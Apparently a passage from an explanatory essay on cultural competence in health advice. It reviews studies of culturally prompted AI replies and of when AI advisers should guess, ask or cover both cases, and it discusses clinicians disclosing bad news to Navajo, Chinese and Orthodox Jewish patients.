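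None of the ten reviews included a randomized trial, so the matched clients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. Clients who ask for a therapist of their own ethnicity may care more about culture than those who don't, and clinics that can offer one may be better in other ways. The weak average effect is still unsurprising, because two people of the same ethnicity may disagree about religion, family and medicine. Jackson and colleagues recommended that future research use several measures of similarity instead of one.

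### Cultural instructions for AI models

Developers can give an AI cultural knowledge in a single sentence. In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this made a difference to the people it was meant for. Community partners wrote messages in Chinese from imaginary Chinese American caregivers, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 replied to 45 of them in two versions. For one version, the instructions began by telling the model to consider the caregivers' Chinese background and to use language, values and a style that fit Chinese culture.

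Thirty-six Chinese American caregivers then rated the replies without knowing which was which.

| Average rating | GPT-4o, no cultural prompt | GPT-4o, cultural prompt | DeepSeek-V3, no cultural prompt | DeepSeek-V3, cultural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence (1–7) | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| Cultural relevance (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.41 |

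GPT-4o improved on all three measures, and 19 of the 36 people liked its prompted replies best. DeepSeek-V3's changes were small enough to be due to chance. The models may have differed because the researchers had developed the rest of the instructions with GPT models. Given this difference, a developer can't assume that a sentence that works in one model will work in another.

The experiment favored cultural prompting because Xie and colleagues left out messages that did not seem cultural, such as one from a caregiver who got a headache every time she saw the hospital bills. In real use, caregivers would also write about problems like bills. A model told to think about Chinese values might respond with a remark about family duty, much as the clinicians in California looked for a Mexican belief behind missed appointments.

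One prompted reply shows the risk. GPT-4o told a caregiver who was struggling with a decision about her mother that her sense of duty and filial piety were clear. Many raters may have found this comforting, but a daughter who resents the mother she cares for might feel that the AI had told her what a good Chinese daughter feels. Average ratings would hide her reaction. The raters were also mostly well-educated women who had lived in the United States for about 20 years.

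Xie and colleagues also concluded that the prompt made replies seem more empathetic by making them more culturally responsive. But the same people rated both qualities in the same survey, so they could have rated a reply higher on both because they liked it overall. The same problem can arise in studies of therapists.

Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, compared several kinds of instructions. They built CultureCare, a dataset of 462 posts from the online forum Reddit by people in distress who had Arab, Chinese, German or Jewish backgrounds. People from each culture marked the parts of a post that referred to it, such as a parent's belief that depression doesn't exist. Three small models then wrote replies, and a fourth model scored them from 1 to 5. These are the scores for cultural awareness:

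| Instructions to the model | Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Play someone from the writer's culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Follow guidelines from cross-cultural counseling | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Use the marked cultural details in the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All three | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

Having a model play a member of the culture is the AI counterpart of ethnic matching. It raised cultural awareness scores somewhat, and for Llama it beat the guidelines and the marked details. But emotional support scores stayed the same or fell slightly in all three models. Liu and colleagues concluded that simple role-play is not enough.

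Human judges agreed. For each of the 12 combinations of model and culture, people from that culture chose the approach that showed the most cultural awareness. The winning approach always included the marked details, alone or with the other instructions, and was never role-play alone. These details came from what the writer had said, so the result supports paying attention to the person over imitating the group. It may overstate what a real chatbot could do, because people had already found the details for the model.

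A high score for cultural awareness does not guarantee a good reply. In one example, a 17-year-old from Sudan wrote that stigma ruled out therapy and that he was considering boxing to manage his anger. The adapted reply told him that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic and suggested talking to a trusted relative or friend. He had not mentioned stoicism, and he presumably knew more than the AI about what people expected of him.

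Two psychologists also reviewed 200 replies. They agreed 80% of the time that the models' replies neither caused nor worsened distress, compared with 28% for Reddit users' replies. This is reassuring, but anonymous strangers on a forum are a low standard for an adviser.

Both experiments measured people's or models' opinions of single replies. Neither followed anyone to see whether they slept better, felt less depressed or got help. They reached the second of the four outcomes used in the research on therapists. The models tested are now old or small, and newer ones may need less instruction.

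### A trial of knowing against asking

None of this research compares an adviser who knows about the client's culture with one who asks the client about it. *The effect of the cultural formulation interview on therapeutic working alliance* (Brand, Groen and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned randomized trial of the asking part, using a standard set of questions with migrant patients. The trial's outcome is the working alliance, so it could show whether asking improves the relationship but not whether patients recover.

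A fuller trial would need four groups, and an AI adviser would be a convenient way to run it. Suppose the participants have high blood pressure, have trouble taking their pills, and have said which cultural background they identify with. The researchers would assign each person at random to one of four versions of the same model:

1. The ordinary version.
2. A version with accurate information about health practices in the person's community.
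3. A version that asks what the person believes about the illness, what matters to them and what gets in the way, then uses the answers.
4. A version that does both.

The direct comparison is between the second and third groups. The fourth tests whether knowledge improves the questions, as the case of the Vietnamese boy with unexplained bruises suggests it might. Because people may respond to any extra attention, the versions that don't ask about culture should ask the same number of neutral questions, for example about exercise.

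The main outcome should be blood pressure after six months, measured by someone who doesn't know which version the person used. The researchers should also record the ratings and the alliance, to find out whether these predict health. They should count harms too, such as advice based on a belief the person doesn't hold, or a delay in seeing a doctor.

Before the trial, participants should privately report which of their community's common norms they follow. Cultural information might help those who follow the norms and mislead those who reject them. If only the average result were reported, these effects could cancel out and the information would appear to make no difference.

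Such a trial would need to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or 1,600 across all four groups. Measuring results separately for people who reject their community's norms would require more. A trial with human clinicians would also need more people, because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results. An AI developer could recruit 1,600 volunteers far more easily than a hospital could, but the result would apply with confidence only to the model tested.

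## When an AI should guess, ask or offer alternatives

Nobody has run such a trial, so for now an AI adviser has to choose between guessing and asking without that evidence. For example, a clinic's chatbot might send patients their test results, and some patients would want their family to hear bad news first. The chatbot can guess what a patient wants or ask. In other conversations, an AI adviser can also write one answer that covers both possibilities.

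### A rule for deciding whether to ask

The following rule uses invented numbers, because nobody can measure a wasted minute and a missed diagnosis on the same scale. It only illustrates what the choice between guessing, asking and offering alternatives depends on.

Suppose a share p of a group holds some preference, and the AI knows nothing else about what the user wants. If the AI guesses the majority view, it will be wrong for the smaller of p and 1 − p. Call the loss from a wrong guess L and the cost of asking c, which includes the user's time and annoyance. A correct answer prevents the whole loss, so asking is worthwhile when:

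(the smaller of p and 1 − p) × L > c

Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong guess a penalty of 5. In Blackhall's survey on telling patients about cancer, Korean Americans split roughly 53% to 47%. If an AI guesses the majority preference in a group split this way, it will be wrong 47% of the time, for an expected penalty of 0.47 × 5 = 2.35. That is higher than the penalty for asking, so the AI should ask. If 90% of the group holds the preference, the expected penalty for guessing falls to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the AI should guess.

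The two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients from some group want their family to hear bad news first. Telling one of these patients directly does 5 units of harm, but keeping the diagnosis from a patient who wanted it does 50, because she may lose the chance to choose her treatment. If the chatbot always goes to the family, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5. If it always tells the patient, the expected harm is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Telling the patient is therefore the better guess, even though 90% of these patients want their family told first, and asking is better than either guess.

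People also give wrong answers. A son may misjudge what his mother wants, or a patient may agree to something out of politeness or because a relative is reading the screen. The table shows the expected losses when the chatbot follows every answer, including the loss from asking itself.

| Share who want the family told first | Loss from each mistake | Best guess | Ask, all answers right | Ask, 10% of answers wrong |
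|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 5 for either | 2.35 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5 for either | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 53% | 5 for telling, 50 for withholding | 2.65 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5 for telling, 50 for withholding | 4.5 | 1 | 1.95 |

If 47 percent of a group want to know their diagnosis, 53 percent do not, and withholding it is the worse mistake, unreliable answers make asking patients worse than telling everyone. A tenth of those who want to know would not hear their diagnosis because of a wrong answer. The chatbot could reduce this risk by confirming a patient's answer before withholding anything.

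*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users, proves a general rule for when an agent should ask rather than guess, assuming both possible mistakes are equally bad. The agent should ask when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake, plus the share of answers that are wrong. If those penalties are 1 and 5 and 10% of answers are wrong, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Guessing with a 53% majority would be wrong 47% of the time, so the agent should ask. If 30% of answers were wrong, the threshold would be 0.5 and the agent should guess. The theorem does not establish how often real answers are wrong.

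In real conversations, a request can have more than two possible meanings. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model list what the user might want, assign each possibility a probability, and estimate how much each possible answer to a question would improve its decision. The model asked the question with the largest expected gain, but only if that gain outweighed the burden on the user. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Without separate tuning for each task, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

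When a question concerns culture, the model's probabilities come from generalizations about groups, so using them could amount to applying a list of group traits with percentages attached. A model should therefore rely on a group's figures only until the user says something more specific. If a woman writes that she makes her own medical decisions, the model should go by her statement instead of its estimate for her group.

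Users can also correct a wrong guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that methods for training models to ask often assume the conversation ends once the assistant has answered. In practice, a user who gets an unsuitable recipe can say so and lose only a few seconds, but a correction comes too late for someone who has already swallowed a tablet.

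### Covering both cases in one answer

An AI can often avoid both guessing and asking by writing "if you eat meat, do this; if not, do that." Suppose the extra sentence is a loss of 0.3 for the reader, a question is a loss of 1, and a wrong guess is a loss of 5. If a guess based on the majority is right for 90% of users, its expected loss is 0.5, so covering both cases has the lowest expected loss. It also works for users who would never have answered a question.

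Offering alternatives quickly becomes unwieldy as the number of unknowns grows. Three yes-or-no facts can produce eight combinations, and few people want to read eight versions of the same advice. A reader may also pick the wrong version or skim past the one meant for her. Three short questions would be better, or one question about the fact that matters most.

An AI sometimes has to ask because it can't provide both alternatives. For example, a clinic's chatbot can't both tell a patient her diagnosis and leave that to her family, so it has to ask which she wants, preferably before the test.

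### How an AI's position differs from a clinician's

A clinician's questions use up appointment time. An AI has little need to ration its time, so the burden of its questions falls almost entirely on the user. A patient who has traveled to a clinic will usually sit through ten questions, but a chatbot user can close the window after the second. An AI should therefore ask its most useful question first.

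An AI knows about far more practices than any one clinician, from coining to the fasts of the Ethiopian Orthodox Church. This should help it ask better questions, but the knowledge helps users only if the model applies it. In CCBench-Health, models seldom took account of even the norms their users had revealed. A text-based AI also gets fewer cues than a doctor who can see the patient's face.

Stored memory can make up for some of this. A family doctor may learn over several years that a patient always consults her sister, and a chatbot with memory could learn it from two conversations. But a model with a little information about someone may write as if it had the rest. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models short notes about invented people who wanted advice on health, money, family and work. With the notes, every model mentioned fewer important gaps in its information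 than it did with no information at all. The share of answers containing invented facts rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%.

Memory also creates privacy risks that a doctor's private impressions do not. A note that a user does not fast could cause trouble if relatives share the account. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) suggests profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. Litvak and Liu recommended asking for consent before using their method to gather information.

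It is also hard to tell whether an AI's modest wording affects its advice. A model can write "I don't want to assume anything about your family" and then give the advice it would have given anyway. In the risky conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read, ChatGPT usually already had the relevant fact, such as an ulcer or a recent operation. It adjusted its tone and content to the user but did not add the warnings that the fact called for. A developer can test for this more easily than a hospital can, by running the same conversation twice with opposite answers to the AI's question and checking whether the advice changes when it should.

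### Whether models ask for what is missing

People seldom tell an AI everything it needs to know, and they often don't know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes users who ask for a recommendation and only later mention their medical history. One asked how to lower a laboratory value, then said that a clinician had called it genetic and told them nothing could be done about it.

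Most models in 2025 did not help them find out. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 Americans discussed their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its first reply contained no question in 90.1% of the conversations. Chatbots have since begun to ask questions more often, so this figure may not describe current models.

The missing details can affect safety. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model then scored the advice for safety from 1 to 7, with or without a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the scores fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the scoring model had that description. Adding up to five personal details to the questions did not close the gap, whether they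 were the details people said they would be most likely to mention or the ones professionals considered most relevant. An AI can't rely on users to volunteer what matters, and it may not use the information well when they do.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar problem in real conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a model rate the risk in 5,657 health conversations twice, the second time with a profile of what each user had told ChatGPT earlier. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk the first time were rated high-risk the second. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because a workout plan that suits most people may be dangerous for someone with a heart condition. The users were paid volunteers, and the ratings are a model's judgments of risk, not records of injuries. Still, in many of these cases ChatGPT needed to use what the user had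 already told it rather than ask a question.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, tests whether an AI notices that important details are missing and asks for them. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists this skill, called context-seeking, as one of the benchmark's seven themes and explains how responses are scored. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is its total divided by the most points it could have earned, with negative scores counted as zero.

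The criteria can also reward a model for not asking questions. In one example, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and that the patient's oxygen level is falling. A response earns five points for staying relevant and not seeking unnecessary context, and another five for an early, clear emergency referral. This fits the decision rule, since the delay from each question could seriously harm the patient.

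On the 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-5 scored 0.46 overall and GPT-5.2 scored 0.42. These figures combine all the themes, so they don't show how well either model asked questions. Ravichandran and colleagues reported that their own company's medical assistant scored 0.62 for context-seeking and 0.73 for accuracy. Companies have a reason to present their own products favorably, but this result suggests that a system can be better at medical facts than at identifying missing information.

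A fair test also has to separate the questions an AI must ask from those that are optional. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends listing the required questions before scoring begins. Without such a list, a model could raise its score by asking about everything. The rubric would also give a model credit for a good question even if the patient doesn't know the answer.

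### Teaching models to ask

The simplest method is to tell a model to ask. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives a prompt that tells models to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and give useful guidance while stating their assumptions. All four models tested scored higher on the HealthBench Professional test with this prompt.

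Less encouragingly, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given such instructions either asked a question every time or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. They therefore trained models what to ask, using a reward that depended on whether the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. A second reward, based on whether the request was ambiguous, taught the models when to ask.

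Training can also improve the questions an AI asks. Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, identified qualities of a good clinical question, such as clarity and relevance, and trained models on pairs of better and worse questions. Their models made 56.6% fewer diagnostic errors than comparable models without this training. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that training a model to ask clarifying questions helped it complete more tasks in shorter conversations.

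These methods work best when there is a correct answer to train on, such as a diagnosis. It is harder to reward a model for asking whether a patient wants her brother involved, because there is no correct answer about what she should want. A model trained only on diagnoses might become very good at asking about symptoms without ever learning to ask about the patient's family.

Litvak and Liu tried something that requires no training. They gave models a list of six kinds of facts they might not know about a person:

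- the person's body and health
- their deadlines and stage of life
- the practical consequences of the decision
- their history
- their various roles
- their feelings

The list roughly doubled the number of relevant unknowns that models mentioned and reduced harmful advice. It made some first answers slightly less useful because the models asked questions instead of advising. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4's average usefulness score rose from 3.24 to 3.51 out of 5 after it received answers to its questions. Without the list, its score fell from 3.22 to 3.12.

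This experiment used invented people, and models scored the answers. None of the six categories mentions religion or culture, so a model using the list might ask about a user's sleep and money but not about fasting. A developer could add a category for "beliefs and customs that affect this decision," which would prompt the model to ask about them without suggesting what they are.

### How people react to questions

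People generally like an AI that asks questions, as long as they notice the questions. Sayres and colleagues interviewed ten people who had tried two versions of a health chatbot. Eight preferred the version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

In the next round of interviews, the chatbot put its questions inside longer answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some people hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical, for him to consider on his own. Sayres and colleagues then put the questions in the main column and the current answer beside them, so that users could get help while still being asked questions.

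In the final experiment, the 130 participants used both this version and ordinary Gemini. They found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to them. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference for either on efficiency or future use. This suggests that some people appreciate questions without wanting to answer them again. The participants were all in the United States. The two chatbots had different screen layouts, so the questions alone may not explain the ratings.

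An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a door lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. Each person received one sound answer and two that broke a requirement listed on the screen. For example, the assistant might choose a lock that someone could install himself, as he wanted, but that would arrive a week too late.

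| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because answers given after the questions matched what people had said they wanted. But people also accepted flawed answers more often, especially when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for mistakes elsewhere). They seem to have taken the question as a sign that the assistant had dealt with the whole subject.

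The experiment did not involve health, but the same thing could easily happen with health advice. If an AI asks a patient whether she fasts and then gives her a medication timetable that fits her fast, she may not notice that the dose is wrong. After asking a personal question, an AI should say which parts of its advice the answer changed and which parts the person still needs to check.

### Cultures a model has never met

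So far, the AI has had enough information to recognize that there is something to ask. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) considers what it should do when it has no information about a user's culture. The paper argues that developers can never collect data on every culture, because cultures change and any combination of region, religion, age and occupation can form one. A model may have a lot of information about Indonesia but none about fishing families on one of its islands.

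They explained this with a thought experiment adapted from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Pairs of friends are stranded on two islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without understanding them. It then cuts the cable and answers one island, imitating the friends on the other. This works until a new castaway arrives and asks for a friend whose messages the octopus has never seen.

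The octopus could refuse to answer, which for an AI would mean denying service to unfamiliar groups. It could answer in the style of the people it knows, as models often do with underrepresented cultures. It could stop at fixed intervals to learn new patterns, much as developers update a model with new cultural data, but someone new may arrive between updates. Saha and colleagues preferred that it notice the mismatch, keep the conversation going and learn from the newcomer. They called this ability meta-cultural competence, a term from research on intercultural communication.

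Meta-cultural competence, as Saha and colleagues describe it, has two parts. Variational awareness means knowing that a practice differs between cultures, even without knowing how. Explication and negotiation means telling the user what the AI understands and what it may not know, then learning the rest with as few questions as possible. Meta-cultural competence resembles the cultural humility that Tervalon and Murray-García wanted from doctors, but Saha and colleagues also proposed a way to measure part of it.

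Saha and colleagues use driving as an example. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model should be uncertain when someone asks which side people drive on without naming a country. Once the user names Kenya, the uncertainty should nearly disappear. The researchers measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 25 questions about everyday customs in five countries. Naming Iran reduced the model's uncertainty on only 24% of the questions, and naming India or the United States reduced it on 48%.

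This measure suits traffic rules better than personal values. If half a country's patients want to hear bad news themselves, telling the model a patient's country should leave it almost as uncertain about that patient's wishes as before. A model that became confident would score well but stereotype the patient. However, Saha and colleagues describe culture as a starting guess, to use when the AI knows nothing about a user and to revise as it learns more.

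The octopus keeps the conversation going to avoid getting caught, but an AI adviser that doesn't recognize a custom should say so.

Good questions are hard to generate even on familiar subjects. In *OpenBloom*, Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) built an app that turns articles on reproductive health into quizzes, to see whether questions could help reduce stigma. The quiz questions teach the user rather than gather information about her, but the results are relevant to both kinds of question. Most of the 34 participants were young women at university.

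All eight focus group participants preferred questions to corrections of myths, because questions made them less defensive. One said her mother had taught her to wash her hair during her period because periods make a woman "dirty." She knew this was untrue but still followed the practice as part of her culture. If an app had only corrected the belief, the correction would have repeated what she already knew and would not have revealed why she washed her hair.

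The quizzes fell short of these hopes. Participants found them inoffensive but shallow. Many questions only reworded a sentence from the article, and some asked about its author or web address. One participant compared the quizzes to an attention check. The questions on contraception were also mostly written as if a woman decides alone, though in many families she doesn't. An AI adviser could fail in the same way if its developer rewarded it for asking politely and never checked whether the answers were useful.

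### Starting a medicine during a fast

Suppose a woman writes to an AI during Ramadan. Her doctor has just prescribed gliclazide, a sulfonylurea, for her diabetes, to take once a day with breakfast. She will take the first tablet tomorrow and asks what to watch for. She adds that she has to be quick because her whole family is coming for the sunset meal.

The sunset meal suggests that someone is fasting, but not necessarily her. She may be exempt because of her illness, or she may be a Christian with Muslim in-laws.

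**Guess.** The AI assumes she is fasting and tells her to take the tablet at sunset instead of at breakfast. It has noticed something many doctors would miss, and its answer is short. But if she isn't fasting, she will change when she takes her medicine for no reason. If she is, her doctor might choose the same timing, but the AI doesn't know her dose, her other medicines or how well her kidneys work. It would be worse to assume she isn't fasting and tell her to take the tablet with breakfast as prescribed. If she eats before dawn and then fasts, her blood sugar may fall dangerously low in the afternoon.

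The AI could **ask**, replying only with "Will you be fasting tomorrow?" This leaves the matter to her, and her answer would settle the most important uncertainty. But she is in a hurry and may not reply, which would leave her without a warning. She may also wonder why the AI thinks she is Muslim. It would be better to ask whether she expects to go many hours without food while taking the medicine, for a fast or any other reason. The AI could ask anyone this, including a patient who skips lunch. Even so, a yes may mean only that she intends to fast tomorrow, and she may not have decided about the rest of the month.

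**Offer both.** The AI explains that gliclazide can lower blood sugar too far if she takes it and then doesn't eat. If she plans to eat normally, she should take it with breakfast as prescribed. If she plans to fast, she should call her doctor or pharmacist before the first tablet, because the medicine, dose or timing may need to change. If she feels shaky, sweaty or confused, she should take sugar at once, even if that breaks her fast, and get medical help if she doesn't quickly improve.

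This answer protects her whether or not she fasts, even if she never replies, and it doesn't require the AI to guess her religion. It is longer than the others and she might skim it, so the warning should come first. It also doesn't help her decide whether to fast. She may feel ashamed to eat while her family fasts, or have promised her mother to fast the whole month. The AI can learn this only by asking, so after the warning it could add one question: "If you're thinking of fasting, would you like help planning what to ask your doctor?"

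## When a person's values conflict with the adviser's standard

An adviser who asks good questions will sometimes get an answer that it can't simply follow. The woman with the new diabetes tablets might reply that she will fast for the whole month and wants the AI to tell her it is safe. The AI now knows what she wants, but fasting while taking the tablets is as risky as before.

### What an adviser can change

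Suppose a grandmother has tuberculosis and must take antibiotics for months, long after she feels well. Her doctor can tailor the care at five levels:

1. Language and manner: the doctor works through an interpreter and avoids a word for the disease that her neighbors use as an insult.
2. The reasons offered: she worries little about her own health, so the doctor explains that the pills protect her grandchildren.
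3. The options put forward: she doesn't want anyone to see her at the clinic, so a nurse checks on her by video call.
4. Who takes part: her daughter joins the appointments and helps her decide.
5. The standard of truth and safety: the doctor could tell her what she would like to hear, that she can stop when the cough goes away. But the disease might then return in a form that is harder to treat.

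Cultural competence and cultural humility help an adviser decide what language to use, which reasons and options to offer, and whom to include, but they give much less guidance on truth and safety. Sue and colleagues asked counselors to respect religious beliefs and find translators, and Hook's scale lets clients rate how open-minded a therapist is. Neither helps the doctor much if the grandmother wants to stop treatment after four weeks. Kleinman's method goes further because it ends in negotiation, but doctors have to know beforehand what they can't concede.

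The levels also affect one another. If the daughter does all the talking, her mother may never learn of her own tuberculosis. The choice of who takes part in the conversation then also determines who hears the truth, and many disputes about bad news start this way.

### Bad news on the Navajo reservation

Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of whom worked in Western medicine, for *Western Bioethics on the Navajo Reservation* (1995). According to Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995), their answers reflected a belief that thought and language shape reality, so healing requires people to think and talk positively. On this view, a doctor who lists what could go wrong may help cause it.

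That belief conflicts with ordinary American practice. A federal law encourages adults to write advance directives, which are instructions for their care if they become unable to decide. Writing one requires imagining a grave illness. Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 people about advance directives, and only three found the idea somewhat acceptable. Ten would not discuss it because they thought it too dangerous.

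These ten objected because they believed that speaking of a misfortune is itself dangerous, not because they thought patients were too weak to hear about it. Telling them that patients have a right to know would not have answered that objection.

The study doesn't support silence with every Navajo patient, though. Carrese and Rhodes described the view as traditional but widely held, and wrote that some Navajo people may be comfortable with frank talk about risks, or even expect it. Interviewees who worked for the Indian Health Service said staff had to find some way to raise living wills with every patient.

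*The Curse* (Hudgings, 1995) describes how a doctor on a reservation found a different way to tell the truth. Hudgings saw a 20-year-old man with a swollen finger, a high fever and a loud heart murmur, suspected a heart infection, and admitted him. That evening six relatives came to take him home, and eventually explained that an uncle had died in the same building four months earlier. Hudgings protested that the patient might die if he had a heart infection and left. The patient stayed, but by morning his family was silent and angry.

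A Navajo physician assistant spent 90 minutes finding out why. Hudgings had said that the young man might die if he left, and the family regarded this as a curse, in effect a wish for his death. The physician assistant suggested talking about other people instead: "People who have heart infections can die if not properly treated." Hudgings apologized and used this wording, and everyone was satisfied. The tests for infection came back negative.

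The new sentence contained the same warning, so Hudgings had changed how he gave it without lowering his standard of truth. But a patient has to work out that the sentence applies to him, and one who is confused or very frightened may not. This approach is also harder to use when the doctor is certain of the diagnosis and the patient has to choose between treatments.

### Offering the truth

Benjamin Freedman, a bioethicist in Montreal, proposed a more general method in *Offering Truth* (1993). He was writing about families who ask a doctor to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient. He argued that patients have a right to the truth but no duty to hear it. The doctor therefore asks what the patient already understands and whether they want to know more, and uses the answers to decide how much to say. One patient may want survival figures, while another may ask the doctor to talk to her son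 instead.

American medical ethics now contains much the same rule. Under the American Medical Association's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), doctors should encourage patients to say how they want to receive medical information, preferably before it is available. If a patient asks not to be told, or asks that someone else be told instead, doctors should honor the request if it seems to be what the patient really wants. Except in emergencies, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is unacceptable.

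*Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* (2012) describes a choice that a doctor can offer any patient before a test. The doctor can explain the results to the patient alone, to the patient and family together, to the family first and then the patient, or only to the family, who then decide what the patient should hear. A patient who leaves everything to her family can't give informed consent herself, so the article recommends a form on which she confirms that she was offered the information and names the person who will decide.

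This respects a custom without assuming that the patient follows it. Doctors do not have to guess what a patient wants. Blackhall and colleagues found that older Korean Americans were almost evenly split on whether patients should be told such news. A woman can choose to have her sons hear it, and her neighbor can choose to hear it herself.

Tse, Chong and Fok (2004), in *Breaking bad news*, explained why this need not conflict with Chinese ideas about the family. They distinguished families that decide with the patient, families that decide because the patient asks them to, and families that decide alone although the patient wants to take part. Only the last kind excludes the patient, and an appeal to family harmony can support the other two just as well.

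They also doubted that silence was as traditional as doctors supposed. In a collection of classical Chinese medical texts, they found several passages from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) that told physicians to be truthful, and none that advised withholding bad news. One text called it deceit not to tell the truth after a diagnosis. In a 1996 survey in Hong Kong, 95% of 1,136 people wanted information even if it was bad. Yet in a group of 133 terminal cancer patients there, doctors had told only 68% their diagnosis and 38% their prognosis.

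A survey of the general public may overstate how much sick people want to know. Tse and colleagues acknowledged that someone who wants the truth in principle can still dread hearing it. They cited a British study in which most cancer patients whose doctors had not told them the diagnosis knew it anyway, and the majority did not want to learn more. This is a reason to offer the truth in stages and to offer it again later.

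### When the family forbids the question

Offering to tell a patient the truth works less well when the family objects to the offer itself. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* describes Mrs. K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother of two with advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asked the oncologist not to tell her how serious it was. They said that in their culture, doctors should inform the husband, who would decide with his rabbi what she should know. But when her relatives were out of the room, she had repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know what was happening to her.

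No arrangement would satisfy both sides here. Under Freedman's method, the doctor asks Mrs. K. M. whether she wants to be told, she says yes, and the doctor tells her. Her family would see this as breaking their custom, even if the doctor is gentle and invites her husband to be present. The method is fair to patients who disagree with their families only because it lets the patient decide.

When a family wants a prognosis withheld, *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a paper on an aggressive brain cancer, advises physicians to express respect for the family's values and then explain that the team will not lie to the patient. Physicians can often resolve the conflict by asking whether the patient prefers to receive information directly or through relatives. In *Inpatient end-of-life care delivery*, Canadian palliative care staff who treated South Asian patients similarly felt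 bound to answer a patient who asked directly, but one physician thought it would probably be unethical to force information on someone who had chosen to receive it through the family.

Families can have good reasons for wanting to keep a diagnosis from a patient. In *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, a study of relatives' decisions, one person explained that their mother already had mild depression and would be terrified to learn she had cancer. A son or daughter may well know this better than an oncologist who has only just met the patient. The American Medical Association's opinion allows a doctor to consult the family and delay disclosure, but requires a definite plan so that the delay does not become permanent.

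However, relatives and doctors often guess wrong about what patients want to know. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 98.1% of the patients surveyed wanted to know about their illness even if it was terminal, but 14.7% of physicians believed their patients would want only the family told or would not want to know.

A patient's answer may also reflect pressure. Suppose Mrs. K. M. cancels a meeting with the oncologist after her husband says he will feel betrayed unless she lets him do the talking. She may have decided that his feelings matter more to her than the details, or she may be afraid of what he will do. The oncologist can't tell which without speaking to her alone, and the family may try to prevent that too.

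Asking can also harm some people. A question such as "Would you want to know if it were cancer?" mentions something that some of Carrese and Rhodes's informants would not discuss. A doctor can use the wording that worked for Hudgings and say that some people like to hear everything while others prefer a relative to listen for them. But some patients may object even to this, and the doctor will have to take their silence as an answer for now.

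### A compromise that pediatricians withdrew

Freedman's method needs a patient who can choose, but in 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics faced a case where the patient could not. Some immigrant families from parts of Africa and Asia wanted their daughters to undergo ritual genital cutting, which ranges from a prick to the removal of most of the external genitals. In its policy statement, the academy opposed every form that carried a risk of physical or psychological harm. But it suggested that American law might protect girls better if it let pediatricians offer a "ritual nick," a pinprick or tiny cut that removed no tissue.

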